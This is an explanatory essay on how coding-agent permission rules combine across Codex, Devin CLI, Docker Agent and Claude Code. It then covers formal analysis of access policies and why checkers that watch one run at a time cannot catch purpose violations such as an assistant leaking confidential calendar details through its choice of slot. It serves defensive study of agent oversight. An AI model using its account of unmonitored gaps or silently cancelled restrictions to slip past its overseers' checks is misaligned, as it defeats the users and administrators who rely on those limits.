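OpenAI is moving Codex from sandbox modes to permission profiles, which are named sets of file and network rules for local commands. A profile can be more precise than a sandbox mode. For example, it can let commands write in a project but keep one of the project's folders read-only and hide every file ending in ".env".

A Codex session uses either a profile or the older settings. According to OpenAI, a `sandbox_mode` line in any configuration file Codex loads makes it use the older settings. If a developer writes a profile that hides ".env" files but has forgotten an old line, `sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"`, in another configuration file that Codex loads, the profile and its rule about ".env" files have no effect. Starting a session with the `--sandbox` option also makes Codex use the older settings.

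The exception is a managed list of permitted profiles, which makes Codex use profiles even when the older settings are present. The list also denies every profile it omits, including built-in ones and any OpenAI adds in future versions. OpenAI advises administrators to remove old sandbox settings before introducing such a list. If some computers still run old versions, administrators can also keep the older restriction on sandbox modes until every copy of Codex reaches version 0.138.0.

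Ignoring one system avoids the guesswork of merging two sets of rules that weren't designed to fit together, but it means an old line in one file can cancel restrictions in another file that looks correct when read alone. Applying the stricter system would be safer, but the two are hard to rank because a profile can be wider than a sandbox mode in one respect and narrower in another.

The change has also produced defects. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix in version 0.170.0 (18 November 2026) for permission updates and child threads (sessions that another session starts) losing sandbox restrictions. Crosley quotes an earlier release note saying that resumed sessions had silently used the current defaults instead of restoring their own profile. A user who reopened an old session could therefore have been working under different limits without changing anything.

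OpenAI states that connected apps, tool servers and browser control have their own settings, so even a working `:read-only` profile doesn't make a connected online service read-only. For those services, Codex always asks before using a tool labelled destructive, but this works only if the tool's author has labelled it correctly.

### Folders and paths from several files

In OpenAI's example of an effective profile, the organisation's file adds the folder `~/code/server` and the user's file adds `~/code/mobile-app`. The profile's rules for workspace folders apply in both folders and in the one where the session is running.

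If those rules allow writing, commands can write in all three places. An organisation that listed one folder may have assumed it was the only one, while the user probably saw the second as a small personal addition. Restrictions also apply across folders, so a rule that hides ".env" files in the workspace hides them in the folder the user added. The organisation's file in this example is ordinary configuration, so an administrator who wants a limit that users can't extend has to use managed requirements.

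For file paths, a narrower rule overrides a broader one. In OpenAI's example, a profile denies access to `~/Documents` but allows writing in `~/Documents/codex`, so commands can read and change files in the inner folder but nowhere else in `~/Documents`. If two entries name the same path, a denial overrides permission to write, and permission to write overrides permission to read.

This lets someone block access to a private folder except for one project, whereas an allow rule in Claude Code's permission settings can't make an exception to a deny rule. But anyone checking the profile has to look beyond the line that denies `~/Documents` for narrower entries, including any that another file adds.

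### Administrators' requirements and defaults in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which are only starting values. Managed defaults take precedence over a user's configuration file and command-line options when Codex starts, but users can change them during the session. Codex restores them at the next start. For compatibility with older versions, however, Codex treats two fields in the managed defaults file, approval policy and sandbox mode, as requirements.

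Requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, from Apple's device-management system or from a file on the computer. Each field takes its value from the first of these sources to set one, even if that value is an empty list. Later sources fill in only the fields that are still missing.

Groups of users within the cloud service work differently, because Codex applies only the first group that matches. Suppose an administrator limits contractors to the read-only sandbox and requires the `on-request` policy for all engineers. If the contractor rule comes first, a contractor who is also an engineer gets the sandbox limit but not the approval requirement from the engineer rule. To apply both, the administrator would have to repeat the approval requirement in the contractor rule or set it in one of the other sources.

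Command rules combine in a third way. Codex merges managed rules with the user's own and applies the strictest decision. Administrators can use managed rules to require a prompt or forbid a command, but not to allow one, so a managed rule can never let a command run outside the sandbox. Users also can't use local configuration to weaken managed rules that block reading particular files. Codex can't enforce these file rules without a sandbox, so it stops offering full access when one is set, which an administrator might not expect.

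### Devin CLI

Devin CLI, another terminal coding agent, checks deny rules first, ask rules second and allow rules last. According to Devin's documentation, an ask rule overrides any allow rule, as it does in Claude Code.

One of the examples there shows how hard the order is to keep in mind. It allows a few read-only commands, including `git status`, and puts `exec`, the name of the whole command tool, in the ask list. The accompanying note describes the read-only commands as approved automatically. But under the stated order, the ask rule for `exec` should apply first and cause a prompt for `git status` too, unless Devin treats rules about whole tools differently.

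Devin merges rules from several sources, which it ranks from highest to lowest priority: the organisation's settings, approvals given during the session, the project's local file, the project's shared file and the user's file. The documentation says that no project or user can override an organisation's denial, but it is less clear about what happens when a user denies a tool that a project allows. The ranking implies that the tool is allowed, but the documentation also says that "a deny rule always wins".

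When Devin's sandbox is on, shell commands run without prompts, but the built-in editing tools still require approval because they operate outside the sandbox. If the user approves writing to a folder when prompted, Devin also expands the sandbox so that later shell commands can write there. The user may have meant to allow only one edit by one tool. Approving a read doesn't expand the sandbox, since it covers only the agent's own tools.

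"Allow for project" saves an approval to a configuration file that the team shares, so one developer's answer to a prompt can become a rule for colleagues. A separate option saves the approval only for that developer.

### Docker Agent

Docker Agent runs agents defined in configuration files, which users may download from someone else. It checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an ask rule can't override a matching allow rule, as Docker warns. If a user allows all shell commands beginning with `git` and adds an ask rule for `git push`, Docker Agent runs the push without a prompt, whereas Claude Code and Devin would prompt the user first. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule.

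Docker Agent merges the user's rules with those in the agent's file. A matching deny rule from either source blocks the tool. Otherwise, a matching allow rule from either source approves it. An allow rule from the agent's author therefore overrides an ask rule in the user's own settings, but not a deny rule.

If no deny or allow rule matches in Docker Agent, the result of an ask rule depends on the session's safety mode. For example, if a configuration file has an ask rule for `git push` and Docker Agent doesn't classify the command as safe, it prompts the user in `strict` mode, refuses the push in `restricted` mode (meant for unattended runs), and runs the push in `autonomous` mode. An "always ask" rule that the user sets during a session still causes a prompt in all three modes.

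Docker ranks the sources of the safety mode so that any choice by the user overrides the configuration author's default. If the user hasn't chosen a mode and the author's default is `autonomous`, a new session runs every tool call without asking the user unless another rule or check stops it. Docker recommends that users review other people's configurations or set their own mode. A resumed session keeps its stored mode, so later changes to the default don't affect existing sessions.

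### Four ways to resolve a conflict

The products use a few methods to settle conflicts between rules. To compare them, suppose one rule either blocks every `git` command or requires a prompt first, and another allows `git status`, which only reports the state of a repository.

| Method | Block `git`, allow `git status` | Ask about `git`, allow `git status` | Where products use it |
|---|---|---|---|
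| Deny wins, and ask beats allow | Blocked | Prompt | Rules in Claude Code and Devin CLI; Codex command rules |
| Deny wins, but allow beats ask | Blocked | Runs | Docker Agent rules |
| Most specific wins | Runs | Runs | File paths in Codex profiles and Claude Code's sandbox |
| Last match wins | The later rule decides | The later rule decides | Git's ignore files |
| Ranked tiers | The higher-ranked source decides | The higher-ranked source decides | Docker Agent's safety mode; most Codex managed requirements |

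Both products use the method in the third row only for paths, but the table applies it to commands for comparison. For Codex command rules, the outcomes are for running `git status` outside the sandbox.

None of the four products resolves conflicts between allow and deny rules by applying the last rule that matches, although Claude Code does something similar within its deny list, where an exception must come after the rule it modifies. Applying the last match is simple when one person edits one file, but it becomes fragile when rules come from several files, because the result then depends on the order in which the program reads them.

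"Deny wins" seems best for preventing unintended authority, because a person can rely on a deny rule without reading the other rules. Its weakness is that some people who need an exception will probably delete a broad deny rule instead of splitting it into narrower ones. "Most specific wins" makes exceptions easy, and ranked tiers let an organisation make one decision for everyone, but both require the reader to know about other entries or files.

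Products use several methods to combine settings, so knowing one isn't enough to read a whole configuration. Codex applies the strictest decision to commands, the narrowest entry to file paths and the highest-ranked source to most managed requirements. A developer who expects the strictest decision to apply to file paths too might see a profile that denies `~/Documents` and wrongly conclude that every folder inside it is blocked, when a narrower entry could allow access to one of them.

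## Formal methods for computing what a set of permission rules allows

A person reading a long permission file can easily miss a single entry that changes what the file allows. If the rules have an exact mathematical meaning, a program can check the whole file against every possible request. Researchers have worked on such methods since the 1970s, first for operating systems and later for business software and cloud services. These methods suit an agent tool's written rules, but hooks and automated reviewers are much harder to analyse.

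### A policy as a function

*Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) treats a policy as a function that takes a request and returns a decision. For an agent tool, the request is a proposed tool call and the decision is allow, ask or deny.

A set of rules and a combining method define the function. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) defines a rule as a pair (*b*, *p*), where *b* is allow, ask or deny and *p* is a pattern that matches certain calls. A policy *R* is a finite collection of such pairs. The combining method determines the decision when several rules match or none do. Under Claude Code's order, for example, the function returns the strictest decision among the matching rules, or the decision the permission mode prescribes if no rule matches.

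Combining the same rules by a different method produces a different function, so Docker Agent and Claude Code can produce different decisions from identical rules.

Testing checks a policy one request at a time, so it can't cover the unlimited number of commands an agent could propose. If the policy is written as a function, an analyst can check all possible commands at once, for example to determine whether any call that changes the "docs" folder can run without a permission prompt.

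Many analysis tools handle only decisions with two values. An analyst can still use them on a policy that allows, prompts or denies by splitting it into two yes-or-no questions, whether a call runs without a prompt and whether it can run at all. The calls that prompt are those where the first answer is no and the second is yes.

### The denied set

Fei and colleagues use the term "reader" for any check that reads the policy and blocks some actions. They count four readers in Claude Code: the permission check and three sandbox lists, for file reads, file writes and network connections. The denied set, written *M*(*R*), contains every action that at least one reader blocks under the policy *R*. Each entry also records which reader blocks the action, because opening a file with the built-in Read tool and opening it from a shell command are different actions.

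Ask rules add nothing to the denied set, because whoever answers the prompt can approve the call. The set contains only calls that would be refused even if every prompt were approved.

Fei and colleagues use the denied set to define a safe policy change. Every later policy *R* must deny everything that the owner's original policy *R*₀ denied, so *M*(*R*) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀). A program can guarantee this by accepting only changes that remove nothing from the current denied set. If it keeps no record of who wrote each rule, it cannot safely accept any other change from someone who isn't the owner, because a removed restriction might have been the owner's. Fei and colleagues found that several deployed agent tools do not always meet the condition.

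A stricter version of the test also rejects changes that let a call run without a prompt it previously required. It ranks outcomes from least to most strict as allow, prompt and deny, and requires that no call's outcome become less strict. Replacing an ask rule for `git push` with an allow rule leaves the set of denied calls unchanged, so the change passes the basic test but fails the stricter one.

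### Monotonicity

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call a method of combining rules monotonic if adding a rule can never turn a granted request into a refused one. They show that XACML, a standard language for access policies, lacks this property. In their example, a policy's only rule lets everyone use a log, so a doctor's request succeeds. Adding a rule before it that denies doctors makes the same request fail.

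Any language in which a deny rule can override an allow rule behaves like this. A reader who finds a matching allow rule still has to check the rest of the policy, including rules in other files, for a deny rule that overrides it. If the language had only allow rules, the reader could stop at the first match. Deleting a deny rule can also increase what an agent may do, so a shorter settings file doesn't necessarily grant less. Deny rules are a quick way to rule out exceptional cases, and Tschantz and Krishnamurthi don't conclude that languages should avoid them.

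When deny rules override allow rules, adding any rule never removes a call from the permission check's denied set. The sandbox's network list refuses every unlisted host, so adding a host to it shrinks the set it refuses. If a Claude Code user adds the allow rule `WebFetch(domain:example.com)`, the permission check still refuses exactly what it refused before, but sandboxed commands can now connect to that domain. An analysis that covered only the permission check would miss this new access.

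### When no algorithm can give the answer

Analysis becomes much harder if people can change the rights while the system runs. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled this with a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then takes simple steps such as adding or deleting a right or creating a new row or column. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

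In this model, a command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't already hold it. The table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks aren't always bad. An owner causes one by sharing a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted users from the table before checking whether it is safe. This check is an exact form of Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could get at file X.

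Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether the rules could let someone gain a given right. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the system's permission table, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the row holds over itself. "Own" rights link each cell to the next, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, which creates a new row when the machine reaches unused tape.

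The right that stands for the machine's final state therefore enters the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine. An algorithm that detected every possible leak would make that prediction, so it cannot exist.

The theorem doesn't rule out analysing a particular system. If no command can create rows or columns, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a program could in principle examine them all. Harrison and colleagues proved that this case is PSPACE-complete, which means it is solvable but no known method is fast on every example. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single step, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected a proof about how hard the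 single-step case is. The original proof had wrongly assumed that those systems were monotonic.

An agent tool with fixed settings is a far easier case, because nothing alters the table. A program decides a single call by comparing it with each rule. To answer a question about all calls, it searches for text that matches some patterns and not others. For ordinary wildcard patterns, there are methods for this search that always finish.

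An analysis of permission rules is valid only while the settings stay the same. Claude Code's sandbox helps keep it valid by protecting the tool's settings files from sandboxed commands. But each time a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the policy gains a rule and someone has to repeat the analysis. Even a correct analysis covers only one call at a time, so it can miss a series of permitted calls that together do something no single call could.

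### How wildcards affect the difficulty

Suppose someone tidying a settings file wants to delete a deny rule that looks redundant. The deletion is harmless if the remaining deny rules still cover everything the deleted one matched. Fei and colleagues proved that the difficulty of checking this depends on the wildcards in the patterns. They consider three kinds:

- `?` stands for one character other than a slash;
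- `*` stands for any text without a slash;
- `**` stands for any text at all.

If all the patterns use the same kind of wildcard, a program can check whether deleting a deny rule changes what the policy denies, in time polynomial in the policy's length. It replaces each wildcard in the deleted pattern with a character that appears in no rule, such as `#`, so `curl *` becomes `curl #`. It then tests whether any remaining deny rule matches that text. If one does, it must have matched `#` with a wildcard, which would match anything else in that position too, so the rule covers the whole deleted pattern. If none does, `curl #` is a command that the policy used to deny and no longer does.

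The shortcut fails when patterns mix two kinds of wildcard. For example, if the pattern `log*` is deleted and the rule `log?*` remains, the test text `log#` still matches, so the deletion would be classified as harmless. But `log?*` requires at least one character after "log", so no remaining rule covers a file named just "log". Several rules can also jointly cover a pattern that none covers alone, as `log` and `log?*` together cover `log*`. Fei and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-hard with two or more kinds of wildcard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They showed that a fast method would also solve a well-known hard problem in logic, checking whether a certain type of formula is always true.

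According to Fei and colleagues, Claude Code's command rules can use the quick method, but its path rules use all three kinds of wildcard. For path rules, a program could use a cautious approximation that sometimes rejects a harmless deletion but never accepts a harmful one. Hardness results describe the worst case, though, and the tools companies use on real policies usually finish in a fraction of a second.

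### Margrave: comparing two versions of a policy

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool for analyzing policies written in XACML. Margrave converts a policy into a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as "is this person a student?" Each path through the diagram ends in permit, deny or not applicable. Margrave stores identical branches only once, which usually keeps the diagram small. To compare two versions of a policy, it goes through both diagrams together and records the pair of results at the end of each path. The user can then list every type of request whose result has changed.

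The main example is a university's policy on grades. Faculty can assign and view both internal and external grades, and students can receive external ones. An administrator adds teaching assistants but carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave reports eight newly permitted types of request, because a teaching assistant, who may or may not also be a student, can now assign or view either kind of grade. Four of the eight involve external grades, which the change should not have affected. An administrator could notice the mistake without having written down what the policy was supposed to guarantee.

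Margrave also found an error that arises only when two reasonable grants are combined. The university lets relatives of faculty take courses and receive external grades, and it lets faculty members assign those grades. A professor married to another professor can therefore both assign and receive external grades, which the university wanted to prevent.

Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working conference-management program, and it compared two versions in two milliseconds. The tool handles only part of XACML, and its diagrams can become enormous in the worst case. It also treats each role, action and resource as a separate yes-or-no variable. That works for a fixed list of roles but not for file paths and shell commands, because there are infinitely many of them.

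### Zelkova: a worked example

Customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, often write policies with wildcards in the names of files and other resources, so AWS has to handle patterns. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into a logical formula. Zelkova then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

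AWS refuses access by default. A request succeeds if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, so a policy's formula is "(allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)".

The paper uses two policies for a course folder called `cs240` as an example. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. An administrator might want to know whether Y permits everything X permits.

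Zelkova describes a request with three variables: *p* for the person or group, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource. `getObject` is the AWS name for reading a file. The statements become:

| Statement | Condition for it to match |
|---|---|
| X₀ (allow) | *a* is `getObject`, *p* is `students`, *r* is `cs240/Exam.pdf` |
| X₁ (allow) | *a* is `getObject`, *p* is `tas`, *r* is `cs240/Exam.pdf` or `cs240/Answer.pdf` |
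| Y₀ (allow) | *a* is `getObject`, *r* matches `cs240/*` |
| Y₁ (deny) | *a* is `getObject`, *p* is `students`, *r* is `cs240/Answer.pdf` |

Policy X permits a request if X₀ or X₁ is true. Policy Y permits it if Y₀ is true and Y₁ is false. Zelkova uses the solver to check whether "X₀ or X₁" always implies "Y₀ and not Y₁", which means searching for a request that X permits and Y refuses.

A reader can follow the search by hand. If X₀ is true, a student is reading the exam. The exam is in the folder, so Y₀ is true, and it isn't the answer file, so Y₁ is false. If X₁ is true, a teaching assistant is reading one of the two files. Y₀ is true again, and Y₁ is false because it applies only to students. Y permits the request in both cases, so the solver finds no counterexample, which confirms that Y permits everything X does.

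X does not allow everything that Y allows. Y lets a student read a file such as `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`, which X doesn't. More seriously, Y lets anyone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant read the exam answers, because its allow statement is broad and its deny statement mentions only students. Whoever wrote Y probably thought the deny statement protected the answers.

The solver's results also depend on the encoding. Each request has a single value for *p*, so the formula can't represent a teaching assistant who is also a student, the case that exposed an error in Margrave's grades policy. If the encoding allowed a person to belong to both groups, X would let that person read the answers and Y would not, so the solver's first result would change.

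Users can also write a requirement as a policy and have Zelkova compare their actual policy with it. In the paper's example, a university wants files to be readable only from its private network. It writes a policy that permits reading only from that network and every other action from anywhere, then checks that its actual policy permits nothing more.

Backes and colleagues report that the problem Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete because of the wildcards, yet it answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs three solvers at once and takes the first answer. If the solvers run out of time, or a policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, it returns "unknown". Two of the solvers couldn't determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, so Amazon wrote the third for such cases. These patterns use only one kind of wildcard,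 so Fei and colleagues' replacement test can settle the question. Replacing each `*` in the first pattern with `#` gives `ab#b#b#b`, which matches the second pattern, so any text that matches the first pattern also matches the second.

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* presents a method for analyzing a single policy when there is no second one to compare it with. The method condenses complicated rules into a short list of statements about who has access. AWS uses it in IAM Access Analyzer.

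### Cedar and its use for agents

Zelkova was built to analyze an existing language, while *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a new one designed with analysis in mind. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The order of the policies doesn't affect the result, and the language has no general loops.

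Because of these limits, Cedar's translation into logic is sound, complete and decidable. This means that any property the analysis confirms holds for every request, any violation it reports can occur with a real request, and a solver can always reach an answer in principle, though some questions may take a long time. Cutler and colleagues found that translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average in their tests. They also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, and they found several bugs while working on the proofs.

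Even simple policies can have effects their authors didn't intend. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing program with a single policy that lets people see their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits the policy into three that are easier to read, one of which forbids access to private photos. The analysis shows that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. When the developer moves the privacy condition into the policy for public photos, the analysis confirms that the new set is equivalent to the original.

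Companies can now use Cedar to control agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against Cedar policies before allowing it. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* adds that when the agent asks which tools are available, the gateway omits any that the policies would always deny. Claude Code does something similar when a deny rule covers a whole tool.

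AgentCore also analyses all the policies together when an administrator attaches them to the gateway, and rejects them if it finds certain errors. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule is plausible, but the first policy has no effect because the second blocks every refund the first would permit.

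In another example, an added condition makes a policy look stricter but permit more. A shop permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The new version permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked. The analysis labels the new version "More permissive" for discounts and "Equivalent" for refunds.

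Such comparisons cannot show whether a policy matches what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but enforces it with the condition `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. A search for contradictions would miss this mistake because the condition is consistent and permits some requests. A comparison would catch it only if someone had already written the requirement correctly as a second policy.

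Analysis is particularly informative for tools whose inputs have a clear meaning, such as a refund tool, where the amount largely determines what the call does. It is less informative for a shell tool, which receives a line of text that may start any program on the computer. AgentCore's guarantee also covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so it doesn't cover what the same agent could do with a local shell.

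### What a model of an agent tool would have to include

Computing the effective permissions of a tool such as Claude Code or Codex would take more than a formula for the written rules. The table lists the other parts a model would need and suggests how to represent each.

| Part | Possible representation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Patterns and a combining method | They see a command's text, not what the program does |
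| Permission mode | One of a short list of values | It can change other limits, including the sandbox's |
| Sandbox | Sets of readable paths, writable paths and reachable hosts | Some commands can run outside it |
| Hooks | An unknown function of the call | They can be arbitrary programs |
| Automated reviewer | An unknown function of the call and the conversation | It follows no fixed rule |
| Credentials | The rights each one carries at a remote service | Those rights are defined somewhere else |

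Rules are the easiest part to write as formulas, but the results need careful interpretation. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi point out that in some policy languages, leaving a fact out of a request can turn a refusal into a grant. In their log example, a doctor gets access if the request doesn't mention that the person is a doctor. They conclude that requests in such a language must "tell the whole truth". A shell command leaves out much of what the program will do, as the "python" rule showed, so a proof might show that the rules deny reading a secret file even though an allowed script reads it. To be safe, anyone modeling the rules should assume that any allowed program can do everything the sandbox permits or, without a sandbox, everything the user's account can do.

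The model must also evaluate the rules and the sandbox together. On its own, an ask rule for the whole `Bash` tool gives the same decision on `npm test` as an ask rule for `Bash(npm test)`, but the sandbox's auto-allow overrides only the first rule. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi say that a combining method has independent composition if the decisions of the parts, together with the request, determine the decision of the whole. Claude Code's rules and sandbox lack this property, so a model must include how each rule is written as well as the decision it gives. The permission mode must be an input to both parts, because `bypassPermissions` also loosens the sandbox's network limits.

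Hooks are harder to analyze because a hook can contain any program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do. For the same reason, no algorithm can detect every leak in Harrison and colleagues' model. An analyst can instead compute an upper bound on the true permissions by assuming that hooks approve everything they can, and a lower bound by assuming that they block everything.

The upper limit is more useful when deny rules take precedence over approvals. Claude Code's deny rules lower this limit because they hold even if a hook approves everything. Where a mod can override deny rules, as on a typical personal account, an analyst who knows nothing about the mod has to assume it might approve any call, so the deny rules no longer lower the limit.

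The same approach works for an automated reviewer. It reads the conversation as well as the proposed call, so it may approve a command in one session and block the identical command in another. An upper limit on what the agent could do should therefore count every call that reaches the reviewer as possibly allowed. This limit doesn't reflect how many dangerous calls the reviewer blocks, which has to be measured by experiment.

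Credentials extend the problem beyond the user's computer. If a command can read a cloud key and reach the cloud service, what it can do there depends on the service's own policy for that key. For AWS, Zelkova can analyse that policy. A complete model would need a similar analysis for every other service the agent can reach, and some services may not publish their rules in a form that a program can analyse.

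A model also has to match the software it describes. Cutler and colleagues explain that the Cedar team runs large numbers of random tests to check that the working program matches its mathematical model. Before Anthropic fixed a defect that let allow rules override administrators' ask rules, a model of Claude Code based only on its documentation could have predicted prompts that never appeared.

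## Why a sequence of permitted actions can exceed what was authorised

An agent can exceed a limit even when each of its tool calls is allowed. *Matoi* (2026), a paper on authorising agents, gives the example of a $100 limit on each refund and a $100 limit on total refunds. Two refunds of, say, $80 each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second. In the Claude Code and Codex examples, combined settings unexpectedly allowed an individual call, whereas here somebody meant to permit each call but not their combined effect.

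### The scheduling assistant

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study such cases using the example of a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting next week and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also read why the user is busy, but those reasons must not affect what it tells anyone. It reads the calendar, chooses a slot and sends a proposal, and each step passes its own check.

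Suppose two runs have the same free slots and differ only in what fills one busy slot. In the first, it is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, it is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. If the interview changed the offer, the offer carries information about it, even though each run looks fine on its own because the offered slot is free and the message doesn't mention an interview.

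Someone who sees only the second run can't tell whether the assistant picked between two equally good slots, reacted to the interview, or followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in its input, because all three would produce the same message.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

A trace is the record of one run of a program. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a policy that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Anyone with a trace can check it against this policy without knowing about other runs.

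A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Each of those sets is an acceptable collection of runs, so whether a program satisfies a hyperproperty depends on all its runs together. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. If three runs take 0.2, 0.2 and 2 seconds, the mean is 0.8 seconds and the program passes. If they take 1.5, 1.5 and 2 seconds, it fails. Both cases include a 2-second run, so that run alone doesn't show whether the program meets the limit. Every policy on secret information that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property.

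The difference matters because most security controls watch one run and stop it if it is about to break a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that such controls can enforce only safety properties, which are trace properties whose violation happens at a definite point in the run and cannot be undone by anything later. "No sending after reading a file" is a safety property. Its checker needs only two states, one that allows sending and one that forbids it, and it moves from the first to the second as soon as the program reads a file.

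A checker with a little memory can therefore enforce some limits on whole sequences. For example, it could catch the second refund by keeping a running total. The written rules in Claude Code and Codex don't keep one, but a hook could.

Schneider also showed that several of these controls, used together, enforce all of their separate policies and nothing more. In layered settings, another control of the same kind can therefore add restrictions, but it can't enforce a limit on how two runs compare without also forbidding acceptable runs.

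### Which limits a single-run checker can enforce

Pandey and colleagues divide what a user authorises into five concerns. Four of them are essentially limits on a single run, so a checker that can see the relevant facts can enforce them.

| Concern | What it requires | Can a checker that sees one run enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Actions stay within the user's task | Yes, if it knows the task |
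| Provenance | Output doesn't come from untrusted or off-limits sources in ways the policy forbids | Yes, if it records where data came from, though one form brings some false alarms |
| Consent | Disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, singly and in total | Yes, if it keeps count |
| Delegation | The agent uses borrowed authority only after a fresh check | Yes, if it sees the delegation and the check |
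| Purpose | Disclosures depend only on information the purpose authorises | Not in general, unless it accepts false alarms |

A single-run checker can use labels on the data to catch some purpose violations, but the scheduling assistant's message contains no labelled data, only a choice between two free slots.

### The theorem about purpose limits

The purpose limit applies to every pair of runs *t* and *t′* that the agent can produce:

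If low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*)).

Here "low" is the declared purpose and other harmless inputs, and "hi" is the sensitive context, which in the example is the full calendar. The function *D* keeps only what the purpose authorises the agent to use from the calendar, which is whether each slot is free. "Obs" is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the features of that disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers and to whom. In the example, the request and the free slots are the same in both runs but the offers differ, so the pair of runs breaks the limit.

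Pandey and colleagues prove that a checker that sees one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this limit. The proof is short:

1. Compare any run with itself. The disclosure is the same on both sides, so the condition holds.
2. An agent that could produce only that run would therefore comply with the limit.
3. If a checker flags the run, it raises a false alarm against that agent.
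4. A checker that never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, so it detects nothing.

The argument applies whether the checker is a set of written rules, a person reading prompts or a language model. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which is more information than a rule uses, but it still covers only one run.

However, the theorem establishes a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, which leaves room for a checker that accepts some of each. For example, a checker could prevent the leak by blocking every message once the assistant has read the reasons for busy slots, but it would also block honest proposals. The theorem also matters only where the agent has a choice. If the user had told the assistant always to offer the earliest free slot, the free and busy times would determine the offer, and a checker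 could test each run separately.

Language models often answer the same request differently, which makes runs harder to compare. An assistant that picks between slots 10 and 11 by chance leaks nothing, even though its runs differ. There is a leak only if the hidden reason changes the probability of each offer. An auditor can estimate this from many runs, but Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs settles it with certainty for every possible agent.

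A simpler remedy is to write the proposal from the free and busy times alone, so the reasons can't affect it. This applies least privilege to information. It requires an extra run, and the assistant can't use the reasons for helpful purposes, such as working out which meetings the user could easily move.

### Tests of guardrails, judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues assessed six guardrails from their published designs, without running the software. They split the five concerns into eight kinds of failure and credited each guardrail with everything its design could plausibly detect. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covered one. RTBAS covered three and CaMeL five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which label data and track the labels, covered seven, though detecting one of those seven came with some false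 alarms. All six guardrails missed the purpose violation that can be detected only by comparing two runs.

Because none of the designs compares runs, that last result follows from the theorem and isn't separate evidence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) had already acknowledged a similar limit in Fides, which restricts direct flows of data but not what an observer might infer from the order of tool calls. Preventing such inferences as well would practically mean forbidding any tool that may write to a public place once the agent has used one that may read secrets.

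The second test used nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pandey and colleagues wrote ten versions of the scheduling case and ran each three times. The table shows the number of trials, out of 30, in which a judge objected.

| What the judge saw | Eight of the judges | The remaining judge |
|---|---|---|
| The violating pair, one action at a time | 0 of 30 each | Kimi-K2.6: 3 of 30 |
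| An obvious violation in a single action | 30 of 30 each | Also 30 of 30 |
| Both runs of the violating pair together | 30 of 30 each | Llama-4-Maverick: 17 of 30 |

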